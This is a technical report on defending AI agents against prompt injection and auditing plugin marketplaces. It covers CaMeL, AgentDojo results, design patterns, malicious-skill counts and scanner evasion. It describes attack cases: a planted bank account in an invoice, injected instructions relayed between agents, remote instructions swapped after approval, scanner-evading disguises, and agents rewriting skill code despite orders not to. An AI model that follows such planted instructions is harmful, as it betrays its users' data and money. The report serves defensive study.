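The design builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides the work between two models. One, which this report calls the planner, plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other, the reader, reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a printing firm, and the latest invoice in the mailbox names a new bank account.

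1. The planner receives the user's request and a list of tools, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. The harness runs the program and fetches the email. The planner never sees the text.
3. The harness passes the email to the reader, which returns an amount and an account number in a set format.
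4. The harness labels both values. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, describes them, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Any value computed from a labelled one carries the label along.
5. Before the payment runs, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the company's policy permits payments only to accounts in its own supplier records, the harness refuses this one or asks the user.

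If the email also contained an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, fixing the plan in advance would be enough to stop the attack, because the program has no step that forwards mail and the reader has no tools.

The new account number is a different problem because it leaves the plan unchanged. The program was always going to make one payment, and the email only supplies the destination. Willison's original design would have sent the money. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits DeepMind with finding this flaw and fixing it with labels. The labels don't show whether the new account is fraudulent or the supplier has really changed banks, so someone still has to phone the printing firm. But instead of another routine prompt, the user gets one specific question about an account that came from an email.

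### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings: banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. It measures how often attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes.

Several groups have since tested CaMeL or similar systems on the benchmark. Ma and Schmid compared CaMeL with their own system using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues extended the benchmark to groups of agents that delegate work to one another, and ran it on five models. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran the banking tasks with CaMeL and with Randori, their own agent, which has similar labels. *SPA* (2026) tested another design that plans first, with and without data-flow checks.

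| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Schmid | None | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | None | 12.9% | Highest |
| | CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | Not compared here |
| | CaMeL extended to groups | 0.0% | Lower, with a smaller loss for stronger models |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without policies | Some | About 75% |
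| | CaMeL with policies | 0% | 37.5% |
| | Randori | 0.2% | Similar to CaMeL without policies |
| *SPA* | Planning first | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| | Planning first, with data checks | 0% | 29.0% |

Planning before reading stops nearly all of the attacks by itself. When Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies, attacks still almost never succeeded. Garby and colleagues found the reason in the banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that an honest plan would never call. For example, a program written to summarize recent transactions has no payment step, so an attacker cannot use it to steal money.

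The loss of usefulness has two causes. The first is that the model must plan without seeing the data, which weak models do badly. This may explain part of CaMeL's low score with GPT-4o-mini, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as models improve. The second is that strict policies block legitimate actions along with attacks, and a better planner cannot complete a task that the policy forbids. In *SPA*, about 53 percent of trials ended when a data check rejected the plan, typically because it passed untrusted text to a sensitive tool. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with eliminating nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance, but the later runs support the claim about task performance only for loose policies or none.

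Other systems have tried to keep the protection with fewer drawbacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes one that replaces the split between planner and reader with a programming language that rejects forbidden data flows. It blocked all but one AgentDojo attack and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another one, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

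AgentDojo's standard attacks are also fixed, so a defence can do well on them and fail against new ones. *AutoDojo*, a 2026 benchmark, generates new attacks. On the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks to zero, but *AutoDojo*'s attacks raised it to 8.2 percent. Attacks also worked more often when users left more to the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, they succeeded in 66.7 percent of the most open-ended banking tasks and 13.9 percent of the fully specified ones. Filters are more vulnerable to new wording than CaMeL is, because CaMeL's protection does not depend on recognizing an attack.

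### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent once it has read something untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

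| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few preset commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent cannot react to them either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
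| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted text only by reference, and a model without tools reads it | Corrupt the answer that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that passes through the program |
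| Context minimization | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Act through retrieved data, which stays in the prompt |

The right pattern depends on the job. An agent that collects invoices and forwards them to the accounts department can use map-reduce, with a separate model checking each file and reporting only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get a hostile file forwarded, but could do the same by sending a fake invoice. Using such a pattern restricts an agent that answers open-ended questions about a database more, because the agent needs to see the first result before choosing its next query, as a good analyst would.

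### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

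The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers an agent that deletes files or makes a purchase. Meta's example is an email assistant, which a developer can limit in any of three ways: it reads mail only from trusted senders, it works without real data, or it sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

By this test, Yue's agent needed supervision. It read email from strangers, had access to a private mailbox and could delete messages from it. She had asked for supervision, but nothing outside the model enforced it. Meta does not present the rule as protection against an agent's own mistakes, and it warns that a user may approve a request blindly.

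An agent may also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the web first and then opens internal systems with outside communication switched off. Dongol proves that a planted instruction cannot leak anything the agent would not have disclosed anyway, provided that the harness withdraws, no later than the first untrusted read, every tool the instruction could call and never restores them. The proof assumes that the plan was fixed beforehand and that each planted instruction triggers a single call. Withdrawing the tools after the agent has opened an untrusted email is too late, even if the agent has not yet fetched the secret it needs, because its memory may already hold private data. An agent that has to reply to an email after reading it cannot meet this condition, because it still needs the tool for sending.

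### Wrong policies and lost labels

All of these checks depend on somebody writing the right policy. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but worries about leaving this to users, and says he still has trouble with such rules himself after two decades of work on application security. SecureClaw's results show that a policy that is too coarse can let attacks through. In all four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, the exact-approval mechanism worked but approved the wrong action, because the policy allowed it. Three involved a wrong recipient or missing context, and one changed the wrong item in a workspace.

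Labels can also get lost when one agent passes a message to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included it in a message to the third, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which preserves the labels.

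Garby and colleagues found smaller gaps in CaMeL itself, where a secret could affect a value without passing on its label. They used computer-checked proofs to show that their own language has no such gaps, as long as developers label sources correctly and the program does not deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted.

### Tasks that take their instructions from the data

People often want an agent to act on what it reads. If a user asks it to do whatever an email asks, or to pay the bills listed in a file, the agent cannot make a complete plan before opening the email or file. A strict policy blocks such tasks, which accounts for part of the lost usefulness on AgentDojo.

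Randori recovers some of them by letting the planner declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of data. Both of the successful attacks on Randori, out of 1,296 attempts, exploited this option. In each, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the option to trust the file, the harness blocked both the attack and the user's legitimate task. CaMeL's developers exclude this case from what their system is meant to prevent. Labels cannot resolve it, because the user has left the decision to whoever wrote the file.

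Agents that operate a computer through its screen face a related problem because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for each situation it predicted, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These programs needed about eight times as many tool calls as CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, which is more than the rigid design might suggest but still a loss that users would notice.

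### Text that misleads without changing the plan

Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the branches of a fixed plan. If the plan has a branch for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it and land on a hostile website. The agent follows the plan but misreads the screen. Policies are little help because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the first model's reading of the screenshot, but they found attacks that exploit the weaknesses of each check.

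The same weakness exists without a screen. If an email falsely states that a contract deadline has moved, the reader can summarize it accurately and the user will still miss the deadline. The agent has made no payment and sent no message, so a policy has no action to refuse.

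## How plugin marketplaces audit what they list

A marketplace can examine a plugin before anyone installs it, whereas permission layers and approval checks restrict an agent while it works. Marketplace audits cover five measures, and a plugin can pass one and fail another.

### Five parts of an audit

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the publisher's identity | Which account released the plugin, and whether that account controls the name it uses | Whether the publisher is honest |
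| Scanning the files | Whether the files contain known malware or suspicious patterns | What a model will do with the instructions, and what the plugin downloads later |
| Running the plugin under observation | What the plugin did during the test | What it does with other inputs or after a longer wait |
| Signing and pinning a reviewed version | That the user has the same files the marketplace reviewed | Whether those files are safe |
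| Removing bad listings | That new users can no longer install a plugin known to be harmful | What the plugin did to people who already had it |

File scans have trouble detecting harmful content stored outside the files they scan. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, analysed an early skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found no malware in the skill itself. But the skill's instructions told Windows users to download a password-protected archive from another site and run the program inside, which was malicious. Running the skill under observation can catch this, but only if the test reaches the download.

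A digital signature ties a release to its publisher and shows that nobody has altered the files since. Pinning keeps an installation at one chosen version. Both depend on the installing software checking a fingerprint, a short code computed from the files that changes if any file changes. According to OSV, a public database of software flaws, OpenClaw versions up to 2026.4.1 could install plugin archives from ClawHub without checking a fingerprint.

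Pinning also keeps out later changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. A user who had pinned a clean version would not have received that code. Pinning protects less against a skill like Moltbook's, which fetched new instructions from a website every few hours, because its behavior could change without any change to the installed files.

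### One skill's path through ClawHub

Suppose someone submits a skill that claims to summarize log files but includes a script that sends them to an outside server. OpenClaw uses this case to explain why virus scanners are not enough, since such a script is not malware in the usual sense. As of November 2026, the skill would go through these steps:

1. Submission. OpenClaw lets anyone upload whose GitHub account is old enough. The minimum is 14 days, according to *ClawHub*, a guide on the website Clawdocs, up from one week in February. As OpenClaw's *Publishing* explains, ClawHub checks that the publisher may release under the chosen owner's name and validates the skill's name, version and metadata.
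2. Hold. Since October 13, ClawHub has kept every new version unpublished until its automated checks pass. If a scanner crashes or times out, the version stays unpublished.
3. Static analysis. Scanners read the files without running them. TruffleHog looks for exposed passwords and keys. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, compares the skill's stated purpose with its contents. A.I.G, from the Chinese company Tencent, looks for known weaknesses in the instructions.
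4. Review by a language model. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, gives a model the findings from SkillSpector and A.I.G, the files, the access that the skill declares and any context from the publisher. The model judges whether these fit the stated purpose. In this case it should notice that summarizing logs does not require sending them anywhere.
5. Label. If ClawScan finds the skill malicious, ClawHub blocks it. Otherwise the skill's page shows an audit status and a risk level.
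6. Installation. OpenClaw refuses to install a version that ClawHub has marked as malicious. If the status calls for review, OpenClaw prints a summary of the audit and carries on with the installation.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that a label's status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) advises the user how to respond, while its risk level (low, medium or high) describes how much power the skill has in ordinary use. A skill that publishes posts for its user may get "Review" and "medium" without any sign of bad intent. In May, ClawHub (2026) gave "Review" to a tool that searches a skill's folder for forgotten passwords before the skill is published. ClawScan found the tool's purpose and contents consistent, but warned that the tool could print any secrets it found into a log and might read private files if the user pointed it at the wrong folder.

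According to the same label, ClawScan does not run the skill, so ClawHub's process depends on reading the files. The current description of ClawHub's audits does not mention running skills to observe their behavior either. A script could therefore pass the audit even if it behaves differently from what its code suggests.

VirusTotal's role in ClawHub's audits has shrunk. When OpenClaw introduced scanning in February 2026, VirusTotal's verdict decided the outcome. ClawHub sent it each skill's fingerprint, or the whole bundle if VirusTotal had no record of it, and a language model then summarized what the code did. ClawHub automatically approved benign skills, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones, and rescanned every active skill daily. By June, VirusTotal was one of three scanners whose results went to ClawScan. In September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed it,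 but only as "telemetry" that could not replace ClawScan's analysis, and by late November the page no longer listed it.

If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal altogether, it has lost the scanner whose results most often matched its malicious verdicts. In June, ClawScan rated 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those and SkillSpector only 14. The comparison favours VirusTotal, however, because ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before rating the skills.

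Any signed-in user can report a listed skill. ClawHub used to hide reported skills automatically, but stopped after a security advisory showed that four ordinary accounts could hide any skill, including official ones. Moderators now review the reports. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub also checks publishers for signs of abuse every day and may ban an account automatically if the signs persist after a warning. Removal works once someone notices the problem. When Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that ClawHub's scanners had not blocked, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

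### Other marketplaces

Some skill directories do no auditing. Skills.rest and SkillsMP, two large community registries, list skills they find by crawling public code on GitHub, without vetting them.

OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have set up for particular purposes. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 755,297 custom GPTs, in which 2,051, or about 0.3 percent, broke the store's policies, for example by leaking private information. Unlike a ClawHub skill, a custom GPT runs on a server and does not get the user's access to the local computer. A problem that an audit misses can therefore do much more harm on ClawHub, even if its reviewers are just as careful.

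### How much harmful material gets listed

The best-known count of malicious skills on ClawHub dates from early February 2026, before the marketplace scanned uploads. The security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and judged 341 malicious. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported that 335 of these belonged to a single campaign, ClawHavoc.

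The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools, software updaters and Gmail connectors. Their documentation looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section told users to install something else first. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, a data-stealing program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows, it was a program that recorded keystrokes to capture passwords and keys. Victims ran these installers themselves, so limiting the agent's permissions would not have protected them. An audit could have protected them, which is one of the stronger arguments for auditing a marketplace as well as restricting the agent.

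Liu and colleagues carried out the most careful of the large counts. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from Skills.rest and SkillsMP and narrowed them down in stages:

1. They searched all scripts and instructions for 14 patterns seen in known attacks, such as code that reads stored passwords. A language model also read the instructions, because harmful directions in plain English have no fixed form. This left 4,287 candidates.
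2. They ran each candidate several times in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys planted as bait, and recorded its file access and network traffic. At this stage, 762 skills did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762, comparing what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

One of the 157 skills, a calculator, gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Another handled email and secretly copied every message to an attacker. About 84 percent of the harmful elements were in the written instructions, not in the scripts, so a scanner that reads only code would have missed most of them. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

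The figure of 157 is a minimum. When the researchers reread a sample of 413 candidates that they had not confirmed, 1.9 percent were attacks that needed more than one session. If the sample is representative, the unconfirmed candidates included roughly 80 more attacks. Another 93 percent of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds, and the researchers did not establish what those skills would have done. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

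A later study, *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), covered 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP in July and August. Its automated analysis classified about one in twenty as a threat. The researchers read in full 140 of the skills rated benign and found no missed attacks, but they have not yet published how many of the flagged skills were false alarms.

| Count | Skills examined | What counts as malicious | Result |
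|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Koi's own judgement | 341 (11.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 on two community registries | Harmful behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two people | 157 (0.16%) |
| OpenClaw, June 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | A malicious verdict from ClawScan | 206 (0.31%) |
| Pandey and colleagues, July and August 2026 | 6,309 on ClawHub and SkillsMP | A threat score above a set threshold | About 5% |

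### Why the counts differ

Koi's rate is high because one campaign had flooded a small marketplace. Without the ClawHavoc skills, 6 of the remaining 2,522 were malicious, or 0.24 percent, which is close to what Liu and colleagues and OpenClaw found. VirusTotal linked 314 skills on ClawHub to a single publisher. In the larger study, too, one group made 54 percent of the confirmed malicious skills, using a template that imitated well-known brands. The percentage of malicious listings is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers, since one person with a template can raise it a great deal in a week.

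The samples also come from different places and times. Koi studied ClawHub when anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish without review. OpenClaw's count came four months later, after the marketplace had begun blocking known malware. Liu and colleagues studied registries that collect skills from GitHub, including many whose authors never submitted them to a marketplace. Pandey and colleagues excluded both the most popular skills and those hardly anyone uses, so their rate does not describe either marketplace as a whole.

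The share of skills counted as malicious depends most on the definition. In Liu and colleagues' collection, 4.4 percent of skills matched a suspicious pattern, 0.8 percent also did something suspicious in a test, and two people agreed that 0.16 percent were malicious. Many of the skills ruled out at the last stage were legitimate security tools or password managers, which need to handle credentials.

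Counts of vulnerable or risky skills are much higher. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found potentially risky patterns in 26.1 percent of skills, and a Cisco scanner that rated 10.7 percent as critical. On ClawHub, SkillSpector flagged 48.7 percent of skills in June, VirusTotal 7.8 percent, and ClawHub's own static scanner 6.6 percent. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.7 percent of cases. OpenClaw says this is because the scanners look for different things: known malware, dangerous code, and excessive or hidden powers. Headlines that a quarter or half of all skills are "dangerous" are usually based on counts of risky features, which an honest author can include by mistake or because the skill needs them.

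Outside a large campaign, the share of skills that researchers can show to be malicious is probably well below one percent, though the true share is higher by an unknown amount. A user's chance of installing a malicious skill is a different figure, because it depends on what people download. According to TechRadar, a single family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads by August.

### Publishing what a skill can touch

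A verdict of safe or malicious concerns the author's intent, but a skill written in good faith can also cause serious damage. OpenClaw gives the example of one that directs an agent to a command-line tool that can wipe a live system if the agent picks the wrong option. Pandey and colleagues propose that marketplaces also publish an attack-surface profile, which lists the commands, files, network connections and credentials a skill can use.

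To build the profiles, they had a language model read every file in each skill, checked whether the outside software the skill depends on exists, and ran skills in a sandbox while recording their activity. They chose which skills to run without regard to how suspicious the skills looked, which let them measure how much power ordinary skills have. Liu and colleagues ran only the suspicious ones.

| Capability | Share of the 6,309 skills with evidence of it |
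|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Connecting to the network | 31% |
| Using credentials | 13% |

Seven in ten skills had at least one of the more powerful capabilities. The study rated the exposure of about a quarter of skills as serious, five times as many as it judged to be threats. Users can see almost none of this before they install a skill.

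Skill authors can already list the tools that a skill uses, but the list approves those tools in advance instead of limiting the skill to them. In at least one major agent, listed tools run without confirmation prompts and every other tool stays available, so declaring more tools gives the skill more freedom. The list cannot express access to credentials, and nothing checks it against the skill's actual contents. Of 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers could read, only 770 declared anything, and 59 percent of those understated what the skill could do. Skills on ClawHub declared tools about twice as often as those on SkillsMP, but 88 percent of ClawHub's declarations were understated, against 31 percent on SkillsMP. A marketplace that wants accurate profiles therefore has to derive them from the skills' files.

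Besides a risk level, each skill on ClawHub now comes with a Skill Card that describes who published the skill and what it can do, based on ClawHub's own checks instead of the publisher's description. ClawHub also flags code that reads a stored setting or key the author has not declared.

Profiles are most useful when a skill has a capability that does not fit its job. A weather skill that asks for the key to a company's cloud account should deter anyone, even if scanners found nothing wrong. Profiles are less useful for the many skills that run shell commands, because a program with a shell can do nearly anything its user can, and people will soon ignore a warning that appears on half the marketplace. An administrator setting up an agent's permissions or sandbox may find a profile more useful than someone browsing for a calendar tool. The profiles in the study also depend on a model's reading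 of the files under unpublished scoring rules, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce them.

### Precedents from browsers, phones and code libraries

Older marketplaces have had the same problems. Researchers have found thousands of browser extensions that secretly sent out user data. For more than a decade, they have also tested extensions by running them. In 2014, a system called Hulk ran 48,332 browser extensions on web pages designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in 2020 a similar project tested 30,801 skills for voice assistants. Software package registries, which developers use to share code, often remove malicious packages too late. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 74.8 percent of malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python, reached users.

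Android apps and browser extensions must request permissions, and the system blocks whatever the developer did not request. Skill marketplaces lack this enforcement. Studies of the app and extension stores found that developers tend to request more permissions than they need. Skill authors tend to declare less than their skills can do. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, because an undeclared permission would break a phone app but has no effect on whether a skill works. A published profile would limit a skill in the same way only if the harness or a sandbox blocked everything outside it.

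## Why an audit can miss a harmful plugin

Few users can judge a plugin's code and instructions for themselves. A marketplace can review each plugin once for everyone who installs it, so it is tempting to treat its approval as proof of safety. That would be reasonable if three premises held:

1. The version that the marketplace reviewed is the version that runs.
2. Reviewers can recognize harm when it is in front of them.
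3. Harm comes from one plugin at a time, so checking plugins separately is enough.

Researchers found failures of all three in 2026. Remedies exist, but most of them work on the user's machine and not in the marketplace.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning a plugin to its reviewed version is the usual way to keep it from changing after an audit. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on September 17, 2026, reported that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the place where a plugin's files were stored could therefore supply different code, and the pin would still appear intact.

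Even a company that had already reviewed, pinned and installed a plugin could receive substituted code without any action by the user, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default.

AIR built working attacks against all four agents in May and told the companies in June. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) described their responses. (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running programs on someone else's machine.)

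| Agent | Response by mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product without a fix and recommended Antigravity, which does not use this kind of pinning |

GitHub replied that its hosting service already prevents the problem. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*.

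The remedy is for the agent to verify a plugin's files when it loads them. It computes a fingerprint of the files it received, compares it with the fingerprint of the reviewed version, and refuses to load the plugin if they differ. A marketplace can't do this for the agent, but it can reduce the risk by restricting where publishers host their files. AIR sells a competing marketplace, so it has an interest in alarming people about the others, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its finding.

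Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, suggest repeating the fingerprint check before every run, which would also catch files that change after installation. This would break skills that update themselves. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the reviewed files were safe.

### Linked content that changes after approval

A verified skill can still send the agent to a web page that nobody reviewed. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill for designing business landing pages. The skill's files contained no harmful code, but they referred the agent to documentation on a site that AIR controlled. The Hacker News (2026) reported that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. AIR changed the linked page after people had installed the skill, and their agents followed the new instructions, which were only to send AIR the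 user's email address.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR published it when it was about to launch its marketplace. The rest of the demonstration is better supported. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review through public GitHub records and found the file still available there three months later. Three weeks before AIR, another security company, Trail of Bits, got past several of the same scanners, as well as ClawHub's own detector.

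A marketplace could respond by banning remote instructions, which would require plugin authors to put everything the agent should follow in the files under review. Anthropic's documentation already warns that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after vetting. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes untrusted external instructions in its list for skills.

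Such a ban would also inconvenience honest authors. Hoppe points out that the directions in AIR's skill were what a conscientious author would write for a new software kit whose documentation was still changing. Under a ban, that author would have to copy the documentation into the skill and submit a new version whenever the documentation changed.

The ban would also be incomplete, because a skill that fetches news or weather needs text from outside, and an attacker can use prompt injection to put instructions in any such text. Marketplaces can reject skills that openly tell the agent to obey a web page, but the harness still has to limit what the agent does with everything else it reads.

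### Skills that change during use

An agent that can edit files can also edit its own skills. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills whose code was harmless when it reached the marketplace but whose written instructions led the agent to change that code during use. A scanner that examines only the code would find nothing wrong with such a skill.

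The researchers sampled 300 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP and tried to introduce 12 kinds of harm into them, such as deleting files, stealing keys or taking over the computer's processor. They ran all 300 with two freely available models, but only 50 with three commercial ones to save money. An attempt counted as a success if the agent correctly added the harmful code.

| Model | Average success across the 12 kinds of harm |
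|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% |

The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on every kind of harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that models become more vulnerable as they get better at following long setup instructions. The averages also hide large differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never added code that sent data to an outside server or downloaded a program, but in 82 percent of attempts it added code that slowed the skill down.

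When the operating system enforced read-only access to the skill's files, the success rate fell to zero. The harmless skills in the test kept working because they did not need to rewrite themselves. Weaker measures were unreliable. Agents sometimes altered the code despite an explicit order not to, and prompt-injection detectors either missed many attacks or flagged many harmless skills.

Read-only files are easy to set up and effective against this kind of attack. Skills could no longer update themselves, but authors could still release updates through the marketplace, where reviewers would see them. However, this protects only the skill's own files. The hostile instructions remain, and the agent may follow them in some other way.

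### Harm that reviewers do not recognize

Reviewers can also miss a problem even when they check the right files. In March 2026 the security company CertiK uploaded a web-search skill with a deliberate security flaw to ClawHub. ClawHub's own review rated the skill suspicious, but VirusTotal's check was still pending, and OpenClaw installed the skill without a meaningful warning. CertiK then used the flaw to run a command on its test machine.

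This failure was partly procedural, since ClawHub treated an unfinished check much like a pass until October. The other part is harder to fix, because a deliberate flaw looks like an honest mistake, and an attacker can exploit either one. ClawHub's language model mainly checked whether a skill's contents matched its stated purpose, and a flawed search skill may well work as described. According to the model's instructions, "Benign" did not mean safe.

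CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* concludes that review can help sort skills and catch obvious abuse but cannot be the main protection. CertiK offers its own skill scanner, so it had little commercial reason to understate the value of scanning.

ClawHub's scanners often disagree, and even a clean result from all of them is weak evidence that a plugin is safe. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners with its own reference judgements for a pool of 276 cases. By those judgements, after weighting, about 24 percent of the cases that no scanner flagged should have been flagged, though a case can deserve a flag without being malicious.

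Combining scanners does not solve the problem, because they often flag different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that 82 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of its three scanners. A marketplace that relies on one scanner will miss the harmful skills that scanner can't detect. Blocking a skill only when all three agree would mean ignoring nearly every warning, while acting on any warning would hold back about half of the marketplace's skills.

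### Disguised skills

Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, measured how well scanners detect malicious skills that have been disguised. They collected 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub, produced versions that looked different but kept the harmful behaviour, and ran eight scanners on them.

One type of disguise got past each scanner more than 90 percent of the time. Another got past most of the rule-based scanners more than 80 percent of the time, and past one that combines rules with a language model 96 percent of the time. In separate tests with Codex and Claude Code, disguising a skill did not measurably reduce its usefulness, so a victim would have no reason to suspect it.

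The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the scanners are open-source and the researchers used their published rules to tailor the disguises. The results show that a determined attacker can defeat a scanner that judges skills by their appearance. They do not measure what share of today's malicious skills escapes detection, since few real attackers may tailor their disguises this way while cruder skills still find victims. ClawHub's current reviewer, ClawScan, was not among the eight scanners tested.

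### Judging a skill by its behaviour

A disguised skill still has to do its harm when it runs. The same team built a detector called SkillDetonate, which runs each skill with an agent inside a sandbox and observes it through the operating system:

1. The agent uses the skill as a victim's agent would. If the skill produces new instructions along the way, SkillDetonate has the agent follow those too.
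2. When the agent or a program opens a sensitive file, such as a store of passwords, SkillDetonate supplies a marker in place of the contents.
3. SkillDetonate tracks the marker through files, programs, network connections and the text that the model reads and writes.
4. It reports the skill as malicious if marked data goes to an address that is not on an allowlist. It also does so if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

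On a synthetic benchmark, SkillDetonate detected 97 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless samples. On real malicious skills, it detected 87 percent. The table compares it with Cisco's scanner and with a language model that was asked whether each skill was malicious.

| Detector | Real malicious skills, undisguised | The same skills under two types of disguise | Harmless samples wrongly flagged |
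|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% and 9.6% | 11.3% |
| Language model asked for a verdict | 84.1% | 79.4% and 56.6% | 14.0% |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% and 90.5% | 2.0% |

Disguises hardly affect SkillDetonate, but Cisco's scanner caught more of the undisguised harmful skills, so a marketplace has reason to use both. The last column makes SkillDetonate look better than it would on an ordinary marketplace, because the other two detectors raised nearly all of their false alarms on harmless skills that the researchers had also disguised. Each of the three detectors wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of ordinary harmless skills.

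Tracking the data keeps false alarms down. When Ji and colleagues switched off tracking in SkillDetonate, the detection rate hardly changed, but the false alarm rate rose from 2 to 16 percent because the tool could not distinguish a skill that reads a password file and also uses the network from one that sends the passwords out.

The 87 percent detection rate is based on 622 of the 703 real malicious skills in the collection. The researchers left out the other 81, whose harm they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. Counting all 81 as misses would lower the rate to about 77 percent.

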